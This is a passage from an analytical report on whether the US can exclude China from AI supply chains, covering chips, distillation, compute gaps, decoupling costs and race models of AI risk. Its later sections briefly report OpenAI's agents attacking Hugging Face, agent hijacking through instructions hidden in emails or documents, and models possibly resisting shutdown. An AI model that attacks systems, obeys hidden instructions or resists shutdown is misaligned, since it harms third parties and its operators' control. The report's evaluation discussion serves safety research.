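Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible restrictions when reports of them appeared, according to the Global Times investigation. Many of these companies presumably save money by using Chinese models. Mark Zuckerberg's opposition is more surprising because his company, Meta, competes with Chinese developers and could gain from a ban. He argues that bans tend to backfire, as The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) reports. Beijing has also been considering export controls on model weights,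 which could cut off new releases too.

### Networks, devices and applications

Several Western countries have kept Huawei out of their mobile networks, which was possible because Nokia and Ericsson sell similar equipment. Doing without Chinese suppliers is harder elsewhere. Since 2018, Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7, helped by subsidised packages that include everything a network needs.

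Devices support the Global Times's argument much better. Between 2017 and 2023, while American tariffs gave companies a reason to leave China, its share of the world's smartphone exports fell only from 50% to 47%, and its share of laptop and tablet exports from 69% to 67%. Chinese companies also make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Buyers could eventually get these goods elsewhere, but the small drops in export share suggest that switching would be slow.

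Chinese applications are the easiest layer of the supply chain to do without. No Chinese seller of online business software earns more than $1 billion a year, while 37 American ones together earn nearly $240 billion. China is stronger in consumer apps. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 324 million monthly users, though ChatGPT has almost a billion. Governments can still block such apps, as India did with TikTok in 2020.

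### The American and Chinese coalitions

Pax Silica, which the Global Times compared with Amodei's plan, is Washington's main attempt to build a supply chain with less Chinese involvement. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU is one of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

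The *Pax Silica Declaration* doesn't name China. Its signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", work with trusted suppliers, and act against overcapacity and dumping, which are common Western complaints about China. But they promise very little. They use verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "believe in", and none of them commits to stop buying anything. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, considers the commitments vague and the criteria for joining unclear.

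The projects are small so far. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, listed a $50 million logistics platform for Panama, a manufacturing course with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines. The activist newsletter Radical Guide's *From a summit in Washington to farmland in Tarlac* (2026) mentions a Pax Silica fund of $250 million. By comparison, China's latest national chip fund has $47.5 billion.

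Washington has considered making membership of Pax Silica exclusive. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. The letter warned that membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Pax Silica, according to the full story on the South African site TechCentral. An American official said "you can't have it both ways". The Chinese embassy replied that politicising technology would stifle AI progress around the world.

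The unnamed rival was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance, and Xi has used it to promote open-weight models.

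The new organisation makes it harder to leave China out of rule-making. Countries can still make agreements without China, which has never been part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on sensitive technology. But if China has its own organisation with dozens of members, excluding it from a Western agreement may produce two sets of rules. Other countries already prefer China's choices in some technical fields. In 2025 Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled that they would follow China rather than the United States in reserving a band of radio frequencies for mobile internet.

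### How third countries have responded

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both coalitions. It joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation three weeks later. During President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, some involving Huawei and a data centre complex. Tokayev later said that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure". As of 10 September there was no public evidence that Washington had asked Kazakhstan to choose between them, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026).

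The Global Times had predicted this kind of behaviour in *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), its August reply to the leaked letter. It argued that no country gains by taking sides and that governments would water down the American demand, evade it or obey it "only in words". Kazakhstan fits the prediction well, but no other member of Pax Silica is known to have joined the Chinese organisation. However, signing up to Pax Silica doesn't reveal much about a country's trade. Japan, a founding member, still buys rare earths from China when it can get them.

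American pressure has worked best where the United States sells something that nobody else can. Huawei's attempts to export small numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia made little progress because buyers feared an American backlash. A country that bought Huawei's chips might have lost access to Nvidia's, which are better and far more plentiful. Washington has no such substitute to offer a country that gives up Chinese batteries or phones.

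Joining the American coalition can have drawbacks too. The Philippine industrial zone will cover 1,620 hectares, partly on land that the indigenous Aeta people claim. One of their elders says the authorities have already told families to leave. Thousands of students walked out of classes in protest in November, according to A Radical Guide, which supports the protesters. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the EU has less bargaining power with Washington because it lacks a coherent chip policy, even though ASML is Dutch.

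### Which kinds of exclusion are feasible

| Layer | Denying inputs to China | Refusing inputs from China | Making rules without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals and magnets | Costly for countries that export ore | Impossible to do fully this decade, costly later | Feasible among buyers, but China controls its own exports |
| Energy equipment | Feasible but of little use, since China makes its own | Costly, mainly because of batteries | Feasible |
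| Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Feasible, though less so each year | Feasible at almost no cost | Feasible, as existing export-control groups show |
| Legacy chips | Feasible but of little use | Costly, and increasingly so | Feasible |
| Cloud computing | Feasible if owners check who rents their chips | Feasible at almost no cost | Feasible |
| Models | Partly feasible, since distillation is hard to detect | Impossible for copies already downloaded, feasible for official use and most new releases | Feasible, but China may lead a rival set of rules |
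| Networks and devices | Costly for companies that sell parts to Chinese factories | Feasible for networks in rich countries, costly for devices | Costly where other countries follow Chinese standards |
| Applications | Feasible but of little use | Feasible | Feasible within each country's own market |

Amodei's request concerns chips, the part of the table where excluding China is most feasible. The Global Times's argument is strongest for minerals and devices, about which Amodei has made no request.

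Retaliation could connect the two. If Washington cut off spare parts for Chinese chip factories and Beijing responded by withholding magnets and tungsten, the supply chain would break in places Amodei never proposed to restrict. This is a plausible version of the step the commentary leaves out, although Beijing would have chosen part of the break. The two governments came close to this in October 2025 but backed off within weeks, and since then both have preferred short truces to testing which side would suffer more.

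## What exclusion does to the pace and cost of development

Chip controls have left Chinese AI developers short of compute since 2022, but on most measures their models came closer to the best American ones until autumn 2026. In November, the US government cut off much of the compute they had been renting abroad, and some now expect their progress to slow sharply.

### How much compute Chinese developers have had

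Moonshot got a lot out of the compute it had when it trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July of that year, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 120 times as many, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score with a margin of error of a few points, Kimi scored 145 and Grok 147. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, trained with slightly more compute than Kimi, scored 140.

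Chinese developers still describe the chip shortage as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the bans on advanced chips were. In December 2025 DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American laboratories could spend huge amounts of compute on research, while serving existing customers used up most of his team's. Developers who want more chips have a reason to complain about the shortage, but admitting that their models are weak can hurt their business.

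Moonshot also ran short of compute in July 2026, after it launched Kimi K3. Demand was so high that the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions and kept its compute for existing subscribers, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*.

Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Software makes the shortage worse. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often run on different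 software systems, so developers waste time adapting their models to each one.

Beijing caused some of the shortage itself. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying any. By the spring of 2026 Nvidia had apparently sold none in China, according to remarks by the US commerce secretary cited in Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. A government desperate for compute would probably have let its companies buy the chips. Beijing seems to have accepted somewhat slower development now to create a market for Huawei.

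### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad almost freely until 19 November, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. The rule requires an export licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, reports this threshold.

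For a frontier developer, 750 H100s is very little computing power. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical in training, they would need more than five months to train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking and 53 years to train one on the scale of Grok 4.

Moonshot used Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3. Losing access to them entirely would stretch the time between its major models from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the company told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Sources in the same report say that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers face a clampdown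 from both the US government and American AI companies.

Anonymous insiders made these forecasts within days of the rule. Zhipu has already partly worked around the problem with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

### What the 2.7% gap measures

The 2.7% gap that the Global Times cites between the best American and Chinese models comes from the Arena, a website where people type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations rate players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings for March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the best Chinese model, had 1,464.

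By the usual chess rating formula, a difference of 39 points means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The difference is also 2.7% of 1,464, but that percentage means very little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage would fall to 1.6% even though no votes had changed.

The 2.7% gap suggests that ordinary users find the two models about equally good, but Qi overstates it in the Global Times by calling it an "overall performance gap". Most people on the Arena never ask a model to break into a computer network, for example. When testers measured that ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That test is more relevant than the Arena to the botnet that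 worries Amodei. Companies can also tune a model to please Arena voters, as Stanford HAI acknowledges.

Amodei's plan would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead, so the most useful measure of that lead is time. On Epoch's index, Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released that April, though their margins of error overlap.

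Epoch's 2026 figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a rough guide to China's position because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Since January, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. This lag is shorter than the seven-month figure, but progress has also sped up. In 2025, the frontier took seven months to rise 7 points, from o3 in April to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. A four-month lag in 2026 therefore represents about as much capability as a lag of seven or eight months did in 2025.

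Other estimates from 2026 show China catching up with the US. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap was about 3%. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April that the lag was "several months or more".

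November's restrictions could reverse the trend. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months. A gap that long would let American companies slow down for longer under Amodei's plan, but still for less than the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

### How much of the catching up was distillation?

The American advisory of 8 September accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Beijing rejected the accusation in public, but Chinese officials had been less categorical in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, includes an American official's account of a discussion in Chengdu in July. According to the official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against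 theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

The two governments therefore disagree mainly about whether it is wrong for Chinese companies to distil American models, and less about whether they do it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many researchers describing the practice openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such use in their terms, but distillation isn't illegal in itself.

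Most of these documents concern small or specialised models, so they don't show how DeepSeek or Moonshot approached the frontier. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot faced allegations in July that it had extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. If both allegations are true, it is hard to say which helped more.

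Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between Chinese and American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Graylin doubts that copying explains much, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That shows China has many capable researchers, but they could be distilling too. He makes a stronger point about detection. American companies run their models on their own computers and can see who is distilling them, but nobody can monitor an American company that has downloaded a Chinese model. Chinese companies may therefore be caught more often even if they distil no more than American companies do.

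Judging by the quantities involved, distillation matters but can't replace compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to train smaller models to reason, so the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complained about would be more than enough to improve a model in the later stages of training. But most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining on trillions of words, which still takes a great many chips.

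The American companies' new safeguards are a partial test of whether distillation was the main cause of the catching up. If it was, Chinese progress should slow as the safeguards improve. One of Reuters' sources said they had already helped to delay GLM-5.5. The rule on rented chips came into force in the same month, which makes the safeguards' effect harder to measure.

Neither government mentions that the answer affects Amodei's plan. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation end up waiting for the owners of stronger models to make breakthroughs. If the American official is right about distillation, Chinese companies would slow down somewhat whenever American companies did, so an American slowdown would use up the lead less quickly than Amodei assumes.

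### Did the controls hold China back or make it self-reliant?

Graylin argues that the controls backfired. He says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. He attributes this to scarcity, which forced companies such as DeepSeek to become efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would once have bought from Nvidia. He concedes that Chinese chips are still one or two generations behind and that the controls limited Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in the near term.

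However, the gap could have shrunk for other reasons. Chinese companies started late on large language models, and it is easier to catch up when others have shown what works. Companies could also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them. Chinese AI could therefore have improved even while the controls were hurting it.

China's drive for self-reliance also predates the controls. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, notes that the Communist Party has long wanted home-grown technology, though American policy made it a necessity. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, already aimed to replace imported chips.

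What would settle the question is a comparison between Chinese AI as it is and as it would have been without controls. Nobody can observe the second, but two substitutes would help:

- **For the claim that controls held China back**, compare developers that depended on rented foreign chips with those that already trained on Chinese ones. If Moonshot's releases move from six months apart to twelve over the next year, while a laboratory using Huawei's chips keeps its old schedule, then the rule cost Moonshot about six months per model.
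- **For the claim that controls spurred self-reliance**, compare the kinds of chipmaking equipment that Washington restricted with the kinds it left alone. If Chinese suppliers gained ground at the same rate in both, the controls changed little. If they gained much faster in the restricted kinds, the controls helped to create the competition.

Both claims may be right at different times. Chinese developers' own accounts are good evidence that the controls are slowing them now, and Chinese equipment makers' rapid growth suggests that the controls will work less well later. Suppose the controls delay Chinese laboratories by six months in each of the next three years but also lead China to produce competitive chips in 2031 instead of 2034. Someone who thinks the next few years are decisive, as Amodei does, would accept that trade, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades, as Graylin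 does, would probably refuse it.

### A worked example of trial-and-error cost

The complaint in the Global Times commentary was more about cost than speed. Its warning about trial-and-error costs makes sense if two countries working separately would repeat each other's failures.

Suppose only one of 100 possible methods works, and nobody has any idea which. Two laboratories can each test one method per round. If they split the list evenly and share their results, one of them finds the working method after 25.5 rounds on average, which takes 51 tests in total. If they share nothing and each keeps going until it succeeds, each needs 50.5 tests on average, for a total of 101. If one failed test in 1,000 causes a serious accident, searching separately also roughly doubles the expected number of accidents, because it produces about 99 failures instead of about 50.

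In an intermediate case, the laboratories search separately until one succeeds, and the other then stops searching because it reads the paper or copies the product.

| Arrangement | Tests in all | Rounds until the first success | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the list and share everything | 51 | 25.5 | 0.050 |
| Search separately, but the second stops when the first succeeds | 68 | 34 | 0.067 |
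| Search separately until both succeed | 101 | 34 | 0.099 |

In this example, the Global Times is right that separation costs more, but separation also delays the first success by a third. Amodei wants that delay if the goal is a method for building more powerful AI, but it is a serious loss if the goal is a method for keeping AI under control. The commentary doesn't distinguish between these goals.

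### Where the example breaks down

Laboratories in the same country also keep secrets from each other, and much of the wasteful repetition in AI comes from this competition between companies. If ten laboratories, five in each country, share nothing, they will run about 505 tests between them whether or not the two countries exchange research, so cutting ties adds no tests. China had 79 large AI models by May 2023, according to MERICS, and Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained that this "battle of a hundred models" spread computing resources too thinly.

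Results also cross borders after a split. Chinese developers usually publish a detailed technical paper with each major model, and anyone can download the weights. The second row of the table is therefore closer to reality than the third, at least for Americans learning from China. American companies publish far less about their best models, so Chinese developers have to learn from the models' outputs, and a crackdown on distillation blocks some of that learning. The Global Times's argument fits this part of Amodei's proposal best, because stopping distillation would make Chinese companies repeat work that others have already done.

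Chip controls have a different effect because they limit how many tests a laboratory can run. If one laboratory has the compute to run only one test for every ten its rival runs, it will have run about five when the rival succeeds after about 50. The total is roughly 55, barely more than if they had cooperated. China would be much slower, but the world as a whole wouldn't run many more failed experiments unless China later ran the remaining tests.

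Separate searches can find different answers. Suppose a line of research has a 30% chance of producing something valuable. Two teams that follow it together still have a 30% chance, but if they follow independent lines with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. Chinese developers with few chips have had a strong reason to look for methods that need less computation than those the Americans use. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model to reason with a technique called GRPO, which compares a group of the model's own answers with one another and so needs less computation than earlier methods. Laboratories elsewhere quickly adopted the technique. Researchers might have taken longer to find such methods if everyone had had plenty of chips and shared every idea.

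How much these objections matter depends on what the laboratories are doing. Repeating an expensive training run that either works or doesn't is mostly wasteful, but in basic research, where nobody knows the best approach, some repetition reduces the risk that one laboratory's wrong choice holds back progress.

### How much American and Chinese researchers still share

The United States and China wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than any other two countries, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2023. The number roughly quadrupled, but in 2021 it grew by only about 2%, the slowest rate in the series. Joint work has continued since then. *Wired* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That was about 3%, roughly the same share as in 2024.

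Researchers can learn from each other without writing papers together, so exclusion might double costs even if only three percent of papers are joint. *Wired* also found 63 papers that used Alibaba's Qwen models and had authors at American organisations. Chinese researchers rely even more on American work. MERICS lists TensorFlow and PyTorch, the American software that most researchers use to build AI models, among the things China would find hardest to lose. It considers access to foreign research more important to Chinese AI than access to foreign money. Beijing has been paying for Chinese alternatives in case Washington ever restricts open-source software, a restriction Amodei hasn't asked for.

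Personal contacts have weakened more. American technology companies have shrunk or closed their AI research centres in China, and more Chinese scientists have been leaving the United States. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from any country has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's latest index. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

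When contacts weaken, scientists probably first stop hearing about each other's failed experiments. They seldom publish failures, so they tend to learn about them from former colleagues or in conversation at conferences. The example above assumes that laboratories share this kind of information. Counts of joint papers don't measure how much of it still passes between the US and China, but a visiting researcher is likely to share more of it than a published paper does.

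### What economists estimate decoupling would cost

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Qi that American zero-sum thinking "has real costs" and splits the global AI supply chain, but didn't estimate those costs. Economists have estimated the cost of much broader splits.

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), by Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, models a world in which rival groups of countries stop trading high-technology goods. It counts the lost trade, the movement of workers and capital into less productive industries, and the slower spread of foreign knowledge. In the model, many economies lose around 5% of GDP. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), also by IMF economists, reports that a split in trade alone could cost the world from 0.2% of its output, if the split is limited and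 countries adapt easily, to about 7% if it is severe. With technological decoupling as well, some countries could lose 8 to 12%.

Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers made a similar estimate for the World Trade Organization in 2022. In their model, companies pick up ideas from the foreign goods they buy, so a country with fewer foreign suppliers learns less. They estimated that splitting the world into an American and a Chinese bloc would reduce incomes by up to 12% in some regions, and that poorer countries would lose the most because they have the most to learn.

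These models support the Global Times's general point that separation makes countries poorer, partly by stopping knowledge from spreading. But they are poor guides to Amodei's proposal, because he wants to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, while the models assume that trade in whole industries stops for years. Their results also depend heavily on how easily companies can find new suppliers, which is why the IMF's range is so wide. And they estimate lost income, which can occur without any increase in failed AI experiments or accidents.

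Narrow controls can even benefit some buyers at first. The Business Times reported that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, while data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but it makes sense that chips become cheaper for everyone else when a large group of customers has to leave the market.

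The best evidence on actual export controls comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. They studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value as investors reacted, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Because companies may cut more ties than the law requires, a ban on a few products could begin to break up whole industrial chains.

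## What exclusion does to the risk of losing control of AI

The Global Times commentary doesn't explain why excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, but researchers who study technology races have given several reasons. Their work also suggests ways exclusion could make AI safer.

### How exclusion could raise the risk

A developer who fears losing a race has less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, gives up some safety for speed and makes its rivals more likely to race too. If so, chip controls could push Chinese developers to rush even while slowing their progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to officials, who might accept a 10% or greater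 chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Falling behind may make people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. No participant risked a real catastrophe, so the experiment can't show how Beijing would behave. But the finding raises a concern about Amodei's aim of leaving China further behind.

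Accidents in one country could also go unreported in the other. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers everywhere could check whether their own agents might do the same. They couldn't have done so if the incident had happened inside a Chinese laboratory that no longer talked to foreigners. Graylin argues that whenever the two countries close a diplomatic channel over chips, they lose a chance to talk about safety. However, chip controls don't have to close such channels. Sun Chenghao, writing for Tsinghua CISS, notes that Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must always control nuclear weapons. That was two years after the first controls on AI chips. The White House has since set up its incident hotline with China while tightening the controls.

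If each government sees less of the other's AI, it may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, though the United States was ahead. Americans can currently see more of Chinese AI than the Chinese can see of American AI. American testers can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, while Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude.

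Safety standards are already diverging. Richard Chen reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that Beijing has started building its own safety tests, partly because of data leaks and hallucinations (false model output that reads as fact). CAICT, a government research academy, also assesses models from companies that register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

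The main US government tester is the Commerce Department's recently renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's description of the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it will focus on. The centre's duties include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. If each country tests mainly for its own worries, a model could pass both countries' tests without anyone checking whether it resists shutdown. Exclusion would make it harder to agree on a common test, though it didn't create the difference in priorities.

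### How exclusion could lower the risk

Each additional developer at the frontier is another that could make a serious mistake. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be 9.6%, compared with 7.8% for four developers. Chip controls would probably delay the fifth developer rather than remove it, so the benefit might last only a few years.

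A longer lead would also give American companies the extra time that Amodei wants, provided they spent it on safety.

Having less compute would also limit what a careless developer can do. A swarm of agents needs many chips, so a Chinese repeat of the Hugging Face incident would probably come later or be smaller. But safety research needs chips too, and a developer as short of compute as Justin Lin's team at Alibaba may well cut safety tests that bring in no money.

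### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines several of these effects in one mathematical model. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

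Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader's safety level is then

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is the leader's lead in capability over the second team. Safety can't exceed 1, so once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

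A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give the leader a safety level of 0.5. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of a successful AI. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI has a 50% chance of working, and the second team values that outcome at 0.6 (1 minus the enmity). The expected value is again 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking.

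If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could overtake it by setting its own safety just under 0.4. It would do so, because losing would be worth only 0.36. The leader therefore can't go above 0.5 without being overtaken.

Exclusion could increase both the lead and the enmity:

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exclusion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
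| Both double | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead doubles, enmity rises by half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Lead rises by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 62% |

Exclusion makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between countries, so the model can't show whether Amodei's measures would help.

The model does suggest that the effect of exclusion depends on how hostile the two countries already are. Suppose the American lead grew from four months, Epoch AI's estimate for this year, to the nine that Ahmed thinks possible, and that capability grows steadily with time. Enmity would have to become 2.25 times as large to cancel the benefit of the longer lead. It could if it started at 0.3 but not at 0.6, because the scale stops at 1. Exclusion would then be most dangerous between countries on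 fairly good terms, which does not describe the United States and China. Real enmity may go above 1, though, because a team could prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, a case that Armstrong and colleagues set aside.

The second team is probably American, which is a bigger problem for Amodei. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of Moonshot, pushing Moonshot sixteen months behind wouldn't make Anthropic any safer. In this model, a longer lead over China helps only if the American companies stop racing each other, as Amodei's second step requires.

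Removing a team altogether would lower the chance of disaster a little. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.6 and enmity is 0.6, the chance falls from 75% with three teams to 67% with two.

Surprisingly, more information can raise the risk of disaster in the model. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1, and enmity at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Exclusion that hid each country's progress might therefore reduce the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

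Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified this result in a 2023 paper. In their model, rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover that they are close. If both governments knew the size of an American lead, the race would therefore be safer when the lead was long but more dangerous when it was short.

Graylin thinks Washington is wrong to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. He thinks a stag hunt describes much of it better. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner does better to chase hares alone. If Graylin is right, restraint is each side's best choice as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too, and exclusion could start a race that neither side wanted.

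Armstrong's model also leaves out the possibility that a losing team causes a disaster, and that teams learn safety methods from one another. A careless developer in fifth place might release an AI that spreads itself. And if Chinese and American researchers shared a way to keep AI under control that took little time or money, everyone could be safer without slowing down.

### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

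Whether the world is safer when Chinese developers have less compute depends partly on how careful they are. Most of the evidence is about misuse, meaning whether a model will help someone do harm. Fewer tests examine whether a model acts against its operator's wishes.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the test.

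GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the AI reads. This is closer to loss of control, because the attacker takes control of the agent from its operator. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to design attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

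A year earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The two evaluations cover different developers, so they don't prove that Chinese models in general have improved.

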